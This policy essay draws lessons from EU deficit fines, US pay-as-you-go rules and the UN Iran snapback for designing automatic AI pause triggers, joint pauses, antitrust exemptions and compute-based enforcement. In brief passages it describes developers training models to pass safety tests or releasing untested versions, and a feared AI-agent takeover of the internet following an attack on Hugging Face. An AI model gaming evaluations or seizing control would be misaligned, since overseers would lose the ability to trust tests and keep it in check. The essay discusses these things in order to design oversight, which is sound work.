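By 2003, the ministers had found that France and Germany had excessive deficits and had given each a deadline to act. After the deadlines passed, the Commission recommended that the ministers find that neither country had done enough, but the vote on 25 November fell short of the required majority. The ministers then adopted conclusions that suspended both procedures and replaced their earlier demands with ones based on what the two countries had promised.

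The Commission sued, and the European Court of Justice annulled the conclusions in *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04* (2004), because the rules listed every situation in which ministers could suspend the procedure, and this was not one of them. But the court would not review the failed vote, since there was no decision to annul. It also accepted that the procedure could stall in practice if ministers did not reach a majority. The ministers could therefore have spared France and Germany lawfully by voting as they did and not adopting the conclusions.

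Seng and Biesenbender (2012) found that the EU never enforced true sanctions between 1999 and 2010, although countries often broke the limits. They expected a 2011 reform called *reversed voting* to change this. Under the new regulation's chapter *Sanctions in the corrective part of the Stability and Growth Pact*, the Commission recommends a fine of 0.2% of GDP once ministers find that a euro country has not acted. The fine takes effect unless a qualified majority of ministers, which is more than a simple majority, rejects it within 10 days.

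In July 2016 the ministers made that finding about Spain and Portugal. Spain's 2015 deficit was 5.5% of GDP, against a target of 4.2%. Both countries asked for leniency, as the regulation allowed, and on 27 July the Commission proposed cancelling the fines. The ministers let the proposal stand on 8 August, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Excessive deficit procedure*. DW quoted Commissioner Pierre Moscovici as saying, "Sanctions, even symbolic ones, would not have been understood by the public."

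Reversed voting had made it hard for ministers to block a fine, but the Commission could still decline to ask for one. The reform even protected the Commission's leniency, because ministers needed a qualified majority to change any of its recommendations on the fines (*Stability and Growth Pact*, a Commission explanation from 2016). Gros (2016), in *The second death of the Stability Pact*, took the episode as the end of the rules' credibility. At that point no country had ever paid a fine for its deficit (auf dem Brinke, 2016, *The excessive deficit procedure has never led to a fine*).

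### Budget cuts that Congress cancels

The US Congress set a trigger for itself in the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010. The White House budget office keeps a running total of what new tax and benefit laws add to the deficit. A law that costs $10 billion over five years adds $2 billion to each year's figure. If the total is a net cost when a session of Congress ends, the president has 14 days to order spending cuts large enough to cancel it.

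No president has ever had to order the spending cuts that the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act requires when new laws add to the deficit overall. Congress avoided the cuts without waiving them, by changing the figures before the cuts came due. The Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026) counts 82 measures between 2010 and 2025 that kept some or all of their own costs off the scorecards, which are the running totals used to decide whether cuts are due. Five laws reset the scorecards to zero, together removing about $12 trillion from the five-year scorecard.

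The largest reset came in 2025, when the total for the following year stood at $529 billion. The law would normally have required cuts of up to $200 billion, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *OMB Confirms Congressional Punt on PAYGO*. The full penalty could not have been applied because, as the Congressional Budget Office (2025) had already warned, the required cuts outside the health programme Medicare would far exceed the money available in the affected programmes.

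Pay-as-you-go may still have had some effect. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Congress to Wipe $3.4 Trillion from PAYGO Scorecard* credits it with keeping many costly bills from being considered. The committee campaigns for lower deficits, though, and bills that never came up are hard to count. Lawmakers could also always exempt a costly law they were determined to pass.

### The sanctions that returned by default

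The United Nations Security Council lifted its sanctions on Iran after the 2015 nuclear deal, in a resolution that also included a "snapback" procedure for restoring them. Any party to the deal could notify the Council of a serious breach. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If that resolution failed, the sanctions would return automatically (UN News, 2025).

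This reversed the usual effect of the veto, which lets any of the Council's five permanent members block new sanctions. Any one of them could use it here to block an attempt to stop the sanctions from returning.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice in August 2025. On 19 September, four of the Security Council's 15 members voted to continue Iran's sanctions relief, nine voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The resolution needed nine votes in favour, so it failed without a veto. JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* reports that the sanctions returned just over a week later.

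The default still made a difference because Russia and China both opposed the sanctions. If those nine members had instead proposed new sanctions, they would have had enough votes, but either country could have vetoed the proposal.

The snapback began only when a party gave notice, so its first step was not automatic. France's representative said that Iran had been abandoning its commitments since 2019, but about six years passed before a party used it. Because one party's notice was enough, no neutral body had to find a breach first. Iran denied any breach, and Russia argued that the process had no legal grounds. Governments that reject a determination have less reason to enforce its consequences.

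| Rule | If nobody acts | Who can stop the penalty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU fines before 2011 | No fine | Enough ministers to deny a majority | No sanctions from 1999 to 2010 |
| EU fines after 2011 | A fine, once the Commission recommends it | The Commission, or a qualified majority of ministers | The Commission had the 2016 fines cancelled |
| Pay-as-you-go | Spending cuts | Congress, whose own laws cause them | No cuts ordered |
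| Iran snapback | Sanctions return 30 days after a party's notice | Nine Council members, if no permanent member objects | Sanctions returned in 2025 |

An AI rule should therefore impose the consequence unless someone acts to stop it, but that is not enough if the party facing the penalty can stop it, as Congress could. The default must also start early enough to cover certification. If a pause follows automatically from a certified failure but nobody has to certify one, the rule has the same gap as the EU fines.

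### Designs that make a waiver harder

Reversed voting is most useful where officials are likely to hesitate. A law could make a pause take effect 10 days after a certified failure unless four of a regulator's five board members voted to stop it. A member afraid to decide could then stay silent without protecting the developer. However, two stubborn members could keep a mistaken pause in force. To avoid the EU's problem, the law should also cover the ruling on whether a test was failed, for instance by treating a completed test as failed if nobody rules on it within 14 days.

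Requiring an outside party's consent helps only if the outsider has little to gain by giving it. The 2025 reset of the pay-as-you-go total needed 60 votes in the Senate, so the majority party could not pass it alone. The Washington Examiner's *Congress used government funding bill to ‘erase’ $3.4 trillion in deficits* describes how supporters put the reset in a bill to fund the government. An AI rule could prevent this by requiring a separate decision on each waiver. But Dewatripont and Maskin argue that when lenders find it hard to refinance a project, managers avoid excellent projects that are slow to pay off as well as poor ones. If waivers were hard to get, a developer might similarly abandon a safe design because it would take too long to prove safe.

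Public reasons for a waiver are easy to require, but they are probably the least effective measure on their own. Moscovici openly explained the Commission's leniency, and the fines were still dropped. A written explanation can also reveal safeguard weaknesses that attackers could exploit. It would be more useful if it had to include a prediction that others could check, such as that no tester will get past the new filter within 90 days.

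A delay before amendments take effect stops a company from changing the rule between a bad test result and a launch. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, imposes such a delay on officials but not on developers. If officials raised the thresholds that determine which developers the law covers, the change could not take effect for at least 180 days. A developer could loosen its own safety framework immediately and publish its justification up to 30 days later. Lawmakers could apply the 180-day delay to both, while still letting developers tighten their frameworks immediately. The drawback is that a bad rule would remain in force for six months. The delay also needs to be in a law or a contract, because a company can repeal a delay that exists only in its own policy.

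If a third party already holds the money for a penalty, nobody has to extract it from an unwilling company after a breach. Under the EU regulation, any deposit a country has already lodged with the Commission becomes part or all of its fine. A developer could likewise place $3 billion with a trustee before training and forfeit it by releasing a model that had failed a safety test. But if the developer could otherwise earn 5% a year on that money, the deposit would cost $150 million a year, which a smaller company might be unable to afford. Someone would still have to determine that the model had failed, and taking the money would not switch the model off.

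Finally, an order should stand during an appeal. Otherwise a developer that expects to lose can appeal anyway and keep selling the model for months. The FRONTIER Act does this, but a wrongly accused developer could lose a lot of revenue. A provisional order can last 45 days, and if it stopped all business at a company earning $65 billion a year, the company would lose about $8 billion in that time. Officials may hesitate to issue an order with that risk, so appeals need to be both fair and fast.

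### When breaking the rule pays

A developer may also break a rule openly and accept the penalty. A penalty deters a company that cares only about money if

p × F > G

where F is the size of the penalty, p is the chance that the company will actually pay it, and G is what the company gains from the breach. In the earlier example, the developer gained $1.5 billion by releasing the failed model. If it has a 50% chance of paying, the penalty must exceed $3 billion. If the chance is only 11%, the rate at which one study estimated that lenders enforce covenants, the penalty must exceed $13.6 billion.

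All four ways of undoing a trigger reduce p. Suppose there is an 80% chance that nobody weakens the rule beforehand, a 70% chance that someone then makes the determination, a 50% chance that nobody waives the breach, and a 90% chance that the developer cannot ignore the penalty. The chance of payment is

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.9 ≈ 25%

The penalty must then be about $6 billion. If requiring outside consent cut the chance of a waiver from 50% to 10%, a penalty of $3.3 billion would be enough.

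Lawmakers could instead make the penalty enormous, but the chance of payment would probably fall as the penalty grew. The EU did not collect even 0.2% of GDP from Spain and Portugal, and the pay-as-you-go formula required more cuts than were available. A $4 billion penalty with a 50% chance of payment is a stronger deterrent than a $20 billion penalty with a 5% chance, since the expected costs are $2 billion and $1 billion. The EU has since moved towards smaller penalties. Under the 2024 reform, ministers may fine a euro country up to 0.05% of GDP every six months until it acts, according to the European Parliament's *The EU framework for fiscal policies*.

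The FRONTIER Act's maximum fine of $10 million a day is less than 6% of revenue for the company earning $178 million a day. This comparison exaggerates how easily the company could afford to disobey, because revenue is not profit and the order might cover only one of its models. But if the $2 billion pause in the earlier example lasted 60 days, the fines for disobeying would total at most $600 million, much less than the $1.5 billion gain. Even if the developer were certain to pay, the fine would have to exceed $25 million a day to outweigh that gain.

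The bill enforces orders through injunctions and prison terms as well as fines. If the government shows that someone has broken an order or is about to, a court must issue an injunction or a similar order. The developer cannot use that case to dispute whether a final order was valid. The prison terms apply to anyone who wilfully breaks an order or directs someone else to.

Dewatripont and Maskin note, however, that threats of prison may not be very credible if the people threatened are needed to finish the project. A government might have the same problem if it needed a company's engineers to contain a dangerous model. A fine of twice the revenue from the banned use would also help, because it would grow with the developer's sales.

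### Which exceptions to allow

A trigger that nobody can waive will sometimes stop a safe model. In the earlier example of 1,000 tested models, 90 of the 170 that failed were safe. Waivers could help if someone can pick out the safe models without releasing many dangerous ones.

Suppose an official can grant exceptions to models that fail. Releasing a model saves the $2 billion cost of its pause but causes $10 billion of harm if it is dangerous. The result depends on how well the official tells the two apart:

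| Official | Safe models released | Dangerous models released | Pause costs saved | Harm caused | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 54 of 90 | 8 of 80 | $124bn | $80bn | $44bn gain |
| Under pressure | 72 of 90 | 24 of 80 | $192bn | $240bn | $48bn loss |

As with pauses, the threshold is one dangerous model in five. The official under pressure releases more safe models than the careful official but still does more harm than good. The calculation leaves out the effect on developers, who may prepare less carefully if they expect a waiver.

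The pay-as-you-go record suggests that a rule can survive a limited exception. The original law let Congress exclude emergency spending and tax cuts, which came to about $2.1 trillion on the five-year count. Almost all of this dates from 2010, soon after the financial crisis, and 2020, the first year of the pandemic. Congress kept most of the $12 trillion from counting by exempting later laws or resetting the total.

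Even so, Congress used the word "emergency" loosely. About $511 billion of the exclusions came from one December 2010 law that extended tax cuts and unemployment benefits. Unemployment was high at the time, so the label had some basis, but the case shows why an exception needs a definition that the people using it cannot write themselves.

The EU also has escape clauses for severe downturns and for exceptional circumstances in a single country. Some flexibility is useful. In March 2026 the EU's fiscal advisers complained that the Commission was applying the rules too mechanically and paying too little attention to other economic conditions, according to Agence Europe's *European Fiscal Board warns against “mechanical” application of Stability and Growth Pact*. But DG Trésor, the French Treasury, notes that the Commission has offered countries exceptions for defence spending since the first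 year of the new rules. If a government expects to spend more on defence for many years, permanently changing the rule would be more honest than granting a series of exceptions.

For AI, the safest exceptions allow a particular activity and leave the rest of the pause in place. For example, a hospital's security team could keep using a suspended model to repair its own systems while the public had no access. The developer's staff could continue testing the model in an isolated environment, since they may need to run it to find out what went wrong. If the test was faulty, an outside tester could repeat it within 10 days, and the pause would stay in force until the new result arrived.

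Each exception should name the users and the purpose, and a body that does not profit from the model should approve the exception. It could last 14 days and be renewed once, only if the developer produced new evidence. After that, the regulator would have to end the exception or amend the rule openly, subject to the 180-day delay.

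## Triggers that bind competitors at the same time

A developer that wants a waiver often has a good excuse because a competitor is about to release an equally dangerous model. If criminals who lose access to one company's model can switch to another's, a company that pauses alone loses customers and prevents little harm. A trigger that stopped both companies at once would remove that excuse.

### Why companies that want a joint pause may not get one

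Suppose two developers' models fail the same test. If only one developer continues, it takes $2 billion of business from the other. Each developer that continues also costs both companies an expected $0.5 billion apiece, because an accident would turn customers and lawmakers against the whole industry. If both pause, customers wait and neither company loses anything.

| | B pauses | B continues |
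|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A: $0; B: $0 | A: −$2.5bn; B: +$1.5bn |
| A continues | A: +$1.5bn; B: −$2.5bn | A: −$1bn; B: −$1bn |

Both companies would rather pause together than continue together. But whatever B does, A is $1.5 billion better off continuing. If B pauses, A gains $1.5 billion instead of nothing, and if B continues, A loses $1 billion instead of $2.5 billion. B is in the same position, so both continue. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

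A guaranteed penalty of $2 billion for continuing would change the result. A would then lose $0.5 billion by continuing alone and $3 billion if both continued, so it would do better to pause in either case. Both companies would pause, so neither would pay the penalty, and each would end up $1 billion better off than without it. Competitors can therefore be sincere in asking for a rule that would penalize them for continuing.

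A mutual commitment can work without a fine if each company can check on the other. Suppose both promise to pause for 60 days, but A secretly continues. B finds out after *d* days and starts work again too. If business moves to A at a steady rate until then, A's gain in billions of dollars is

2 × d/60 − 1

where the 1 is A's expected loss from the danger once both companies have continued. The gain is positive only if *d* is more than 30, so A will keep its promise if it expects B to find out within a month. The drawback is that B punishes A by going ahead with a dangerous model of its own. The competitor clauses in company frameworks have the same drawback, whereas a fine punishes A without adding to the danger.

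The agreement may collapse if one company is hard to observe. Suppose the penalty is $2 billion, but inspectors have only a one in five chance of catching B, which can train its model in a data centre they don't know about. B's expected penalty is $0.4 billion, so it gains $1.1 billion on average by continuing while A pauses. A, which the inspectors can watch, loses $2.5 billion by pausing while B continues. Since A would have lost only $1 billion with no agreement, it will refuse to sign.

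### The Coordinated Pausing proposal

In 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a joint trigger for frontier developers. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones. It also restricts access to similar models already in use and stops publishing related research.
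3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar models and related publications.
4. The developer secures the failed model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards, preferably under an outsider's supervision.
5. Developers resume work only when they reach a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that caused the pause.

The proposal comes in four versions, which differ mainly in who can make a developer stop:

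| Version | Who tests | How competitors learn of a failure | What makes them pause | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outsiders | Published results | Public pressure | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The developer tells them | A contract with penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all developers | The auditor tells them | Each developer's contract with the auditor | The auditor |
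| Required pausing | An auditor | A regulator tells them | The law | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett like the voluntary version least because competition may be stronger than public pressure. They think the law should eventually require pauses, but that until then a mutual auditor is close to the best mix of usefulness and feasibility. With a mutual auditor, Anthropic and Google would have been told in August 2026 that Astra might have reached OpenAI's Critical threshold. If the auditor had treated this as a failure, both companies would have had to pause any similar models until the auditor let them resume.

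The proposal does not set the threshold for a failure or define which models are "similar". Two models of the same size might be trained on different data, and only one might be able to help someone build a weapon. Without a definition, a competitor could avoid almost any pause by arguing that its model was different.

False alarms also matter more when one failure stops everyone. The test in the earlier example wrongly failed one safe model in ten. If five developers each test a safe model, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Requiring a model to fail two independent tests before the other developers must stop would reduce this to about 5%, though it would also miss more of the dangerous models. The developer whose model failed could still pause after the first failed test.

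Alaga and Schuett also warn that a leading developer might fake a failed test to trigger a pause and hold its competitors back, and that a lagging one might do so to catch up. They suggest transparent tests and protection for whistleblowers, since faking a failure would probably take several teams. A developer might also train its model to pass the tests, or release a version the auditor had not seen. They note that outside testers examined a different version of GPT-4 from the one OpenAI released.

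Even an honest pause might achieve less than it seems, because some safety research also makes models more capable. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers can make it both less harmful and more useful. Alaga and Schuett suggest limiting the data and computing power available for safety work during a pause. They acknowledge that they had no empirical evidence for the benefits of their scheme. The pauses of 2026 have provided little, since the companies stopped separately.

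### How the idea returned in 2026

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In September, Amodei (2026) linked to the letter in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for companies to improve their models more slowly. He wanted this because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over much of the internet. He thought even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

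The plan began with embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to accept regardless of what other companies did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. This order makes sense because a company has little reason to accept a limit until someone can check whether its competitors are following it. However, the plan did not specify a test result or capability level that would start a joint slowdown.

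The heads of three competing companies, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, endorsed versions of the idea within hours, according to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026). They promised much less than a joint pause. Altman agreed to admit evaluators. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that this did not endorse the whole plan. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research was unlikely to slow but companies could hold back new abilities from the public. A limit on releases alone would not have prevented OpenAI's incidents of July and September.

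President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Other critics distrusted the person proposing it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive, Amodei, proposed slowing everyone down. Amodei may well be sincere, but a leading company gains if a pause preserves its lead, so outsiders need a better reason than his sincerity to trust the terms.

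In his November sequel, Amodei moved from agreements towards a law. He proposed "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds", as WPXI quotes him, unless safety and security had improved to match. A qualified agency would set the thresholds. Their values are the most important part of the trigger, but Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he did not propose any.

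He was more specific about a waiting period. For the first 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a much more capable model to advance its next frontier models, except for safety work, and the agency could extend the wait. Anthropic's own experiment lasts 14 days and covers each model that "advances the frontier" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A compulsory wait would be the closest thing in the plan to an automatic trigger, though someone would still have to decide which models were capable enough to require it.

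Some critics think these measures are too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. thezvi replies that this is an objection to a unilateral pause, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone.

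The companies have cooperated in smaller ways. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said in September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. But Anthropic's six-week training delay was its own decision, and Amodei presented such measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

### Why a joint pause may break competition law

An agreement between competitors to delay their products normally harms customers, who get fewer choices and may pay more. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. A good motive may not make the agreement legal. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding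 protected public safety.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition and makes them void. It exempts agreements that promote technical or economic progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit, provided they go no further than necessary and leave substantial competition in place. An agreement to pause briefly after a failed test might qualify, but the companies would have to prove that it did, and they could not be sure of this before they stopped work.

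Alaga and Schuett suggest several ways to lower the legal risk. Each company could make its own commitment without discussing it with the others, and an auditor could tell competitors about a failure so that they never spoke directly. Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that they are not competition lawyers, and their suggestions may be too hopeful, because authorities can also treat competitors as colluding when they coordinate through a third party.

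Companies have some room to share safety information. A 2014 statement by the US competition authorities covers technical details of cyber threats, such as signs of an attack and ways to defend against it. A developer could probably warn its competitors about a new method of getting past safeguards. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cautions that the statement does not necessarily cover the pace of development or the timing of releases. Telling a competitor that a model failed a test is much safer legally than agreeing that neither company will release a model before March.

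Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce competition law, was skeptical. In The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he gives his personal view that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an exemption together, because the two could protect them from new competitors. A joint pause would stop the near-weekly model releases that, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026), he had cited a month earlier as evidence of healthy competition.

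Ferguson's objection is strongest if the leading companies choose the threshold. They could set safety requirements that cost $500 million to meet, which they could afford but a newcomer could not. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, similarly wrote that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules. The companies' requests also seem to have grown. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

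Others doubt that companies need an exemption. Lehane did not think they needed one to talk about safety, and Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that competition law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. These arguments are good for sharing information but weaker for agreeing to stop work, which a joint trigger requires.

A company can also describe a plan to the Justice Department in advance and ask whether the department would challenge it, in a process called a business review. Stanley Woodward, the official in charge of the antitrust division, said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". Private parties could still sue the companies after a favourable answer.

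A narrow exemption could deal with most of Ferguson's concern. It could cover only a pause that follows a failed test, with a public body choosing the tester and the threshold. The companies could discuss the danger and the repair, but not prices, customers or unrelated products. The pause could end after 60 days unless the public body renewed it. Smaller developers could join on the same terms without paying for tests designed for much larger models. Alternatively, Congress could require every developer to pause when the conditions were met. That would largely avoid the competition problem, because each company would be obeying the law instead of making an agreement with its competitors.

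### Using computing power to enforce a pause

Alaga and Schuett suggest that cloud companies could help enforce a joint pause by writing it into their terms of service and cutting off computing power to any developer that broke it. They could also check a digital fingerprint of a model's weights to confirm that the version running on their machines is the one the auditor tested.

Large training runs are hard to hide. A run of 10²⁶ operations, on chips that can each do 10¹⁵ a second but average 40% of that in practice, would take about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29 days on 100,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the site would draw 140 megawatts, about as much as a small city. An electricity company or a chip supplier would notice that, and inspectors could compare the chips a developer had bought with the ones it declared.

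A determined developer could still split the run between ten sites that each drew 14 megawatts. Alternatively, if it reduced the computing power needed for training by 99%, as Pistillo and Villalobos consider possible for models that compute more when they answer, 1,000 chips could finish the run in the same 29 days. A limit on training also doesn't stop a company from using a dangerous model it has already finished. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power, and he is probably right when it comes to deciding when a pause should start. Computing records are more useful for checking that everyone has stopped.

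Alaga and Schuett warn that abilities could jump when such a pause ends if developers improve their methods on small models in the meantime. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, more computing power and better algorithms together produce a ninefold gain. If companies kept buying chips and improving algorithms during a one-year ban on large training runs, they could make that whole gain in their first run afterwards. Regulators could raise the permitted size of training runs in stages, with tests at each stage.

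### Including China

American companies cannot pause very often if they want to stay ahead of Chinese ones. Amodei estimates that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. One six-week pause would use up little of that lead, but a rule that applied after every failed test might cause four in a year. If Chinese developers continued at full speed, those 24 weeks would use up almost all of a six-month lead.

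Alaga and Schuett thought in 2023 that people exaggerated the worry about China catching up during a pause. They expected pauses to be too short for that, US export controls to keep advanced chips away from Chinese companies, and fear of the Communist Party to discourage those companies from building frontier language models. The argument about chips is still somewhat persuasive. Amodei wants to tighten the controls and limit China's remote access to foreign data centres, and thezvi agrees that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions.

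Chip controls can make an agreement harder to reach. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development through technological barriers, according to Alberto. Chinese officials have little reason to accept a pause they think would preserve an American lead. The United States could offer to relax some controls in return for inspections, but it would give up part of its advantage before knowing whether the inspections worked.

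Verification is also harder between countries. Within the United States, a court can order a company to hand over its training records, and embedded evaluators can talk to its staff. Two competing governments are unlikely to give each other's inspectors that kind of access to their most important data centres. Each is then in the position of company A in the example, afraid to stop because the other may be continuing in secret.

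During a state visit in September, the White House announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed both the steps and the White House's encouragement of further cooperation. A hotline could carry the warning that Coordinated Pausing requires when a model fails, but it would not oblige the country receiving the warning to stop anything. The United States and China could start by agreeing which incidents and test results to report, and how quickly. That would require no pause or inspection, and each side could check the other's reports against what it learned by other means before relying on them for a larger agreement.
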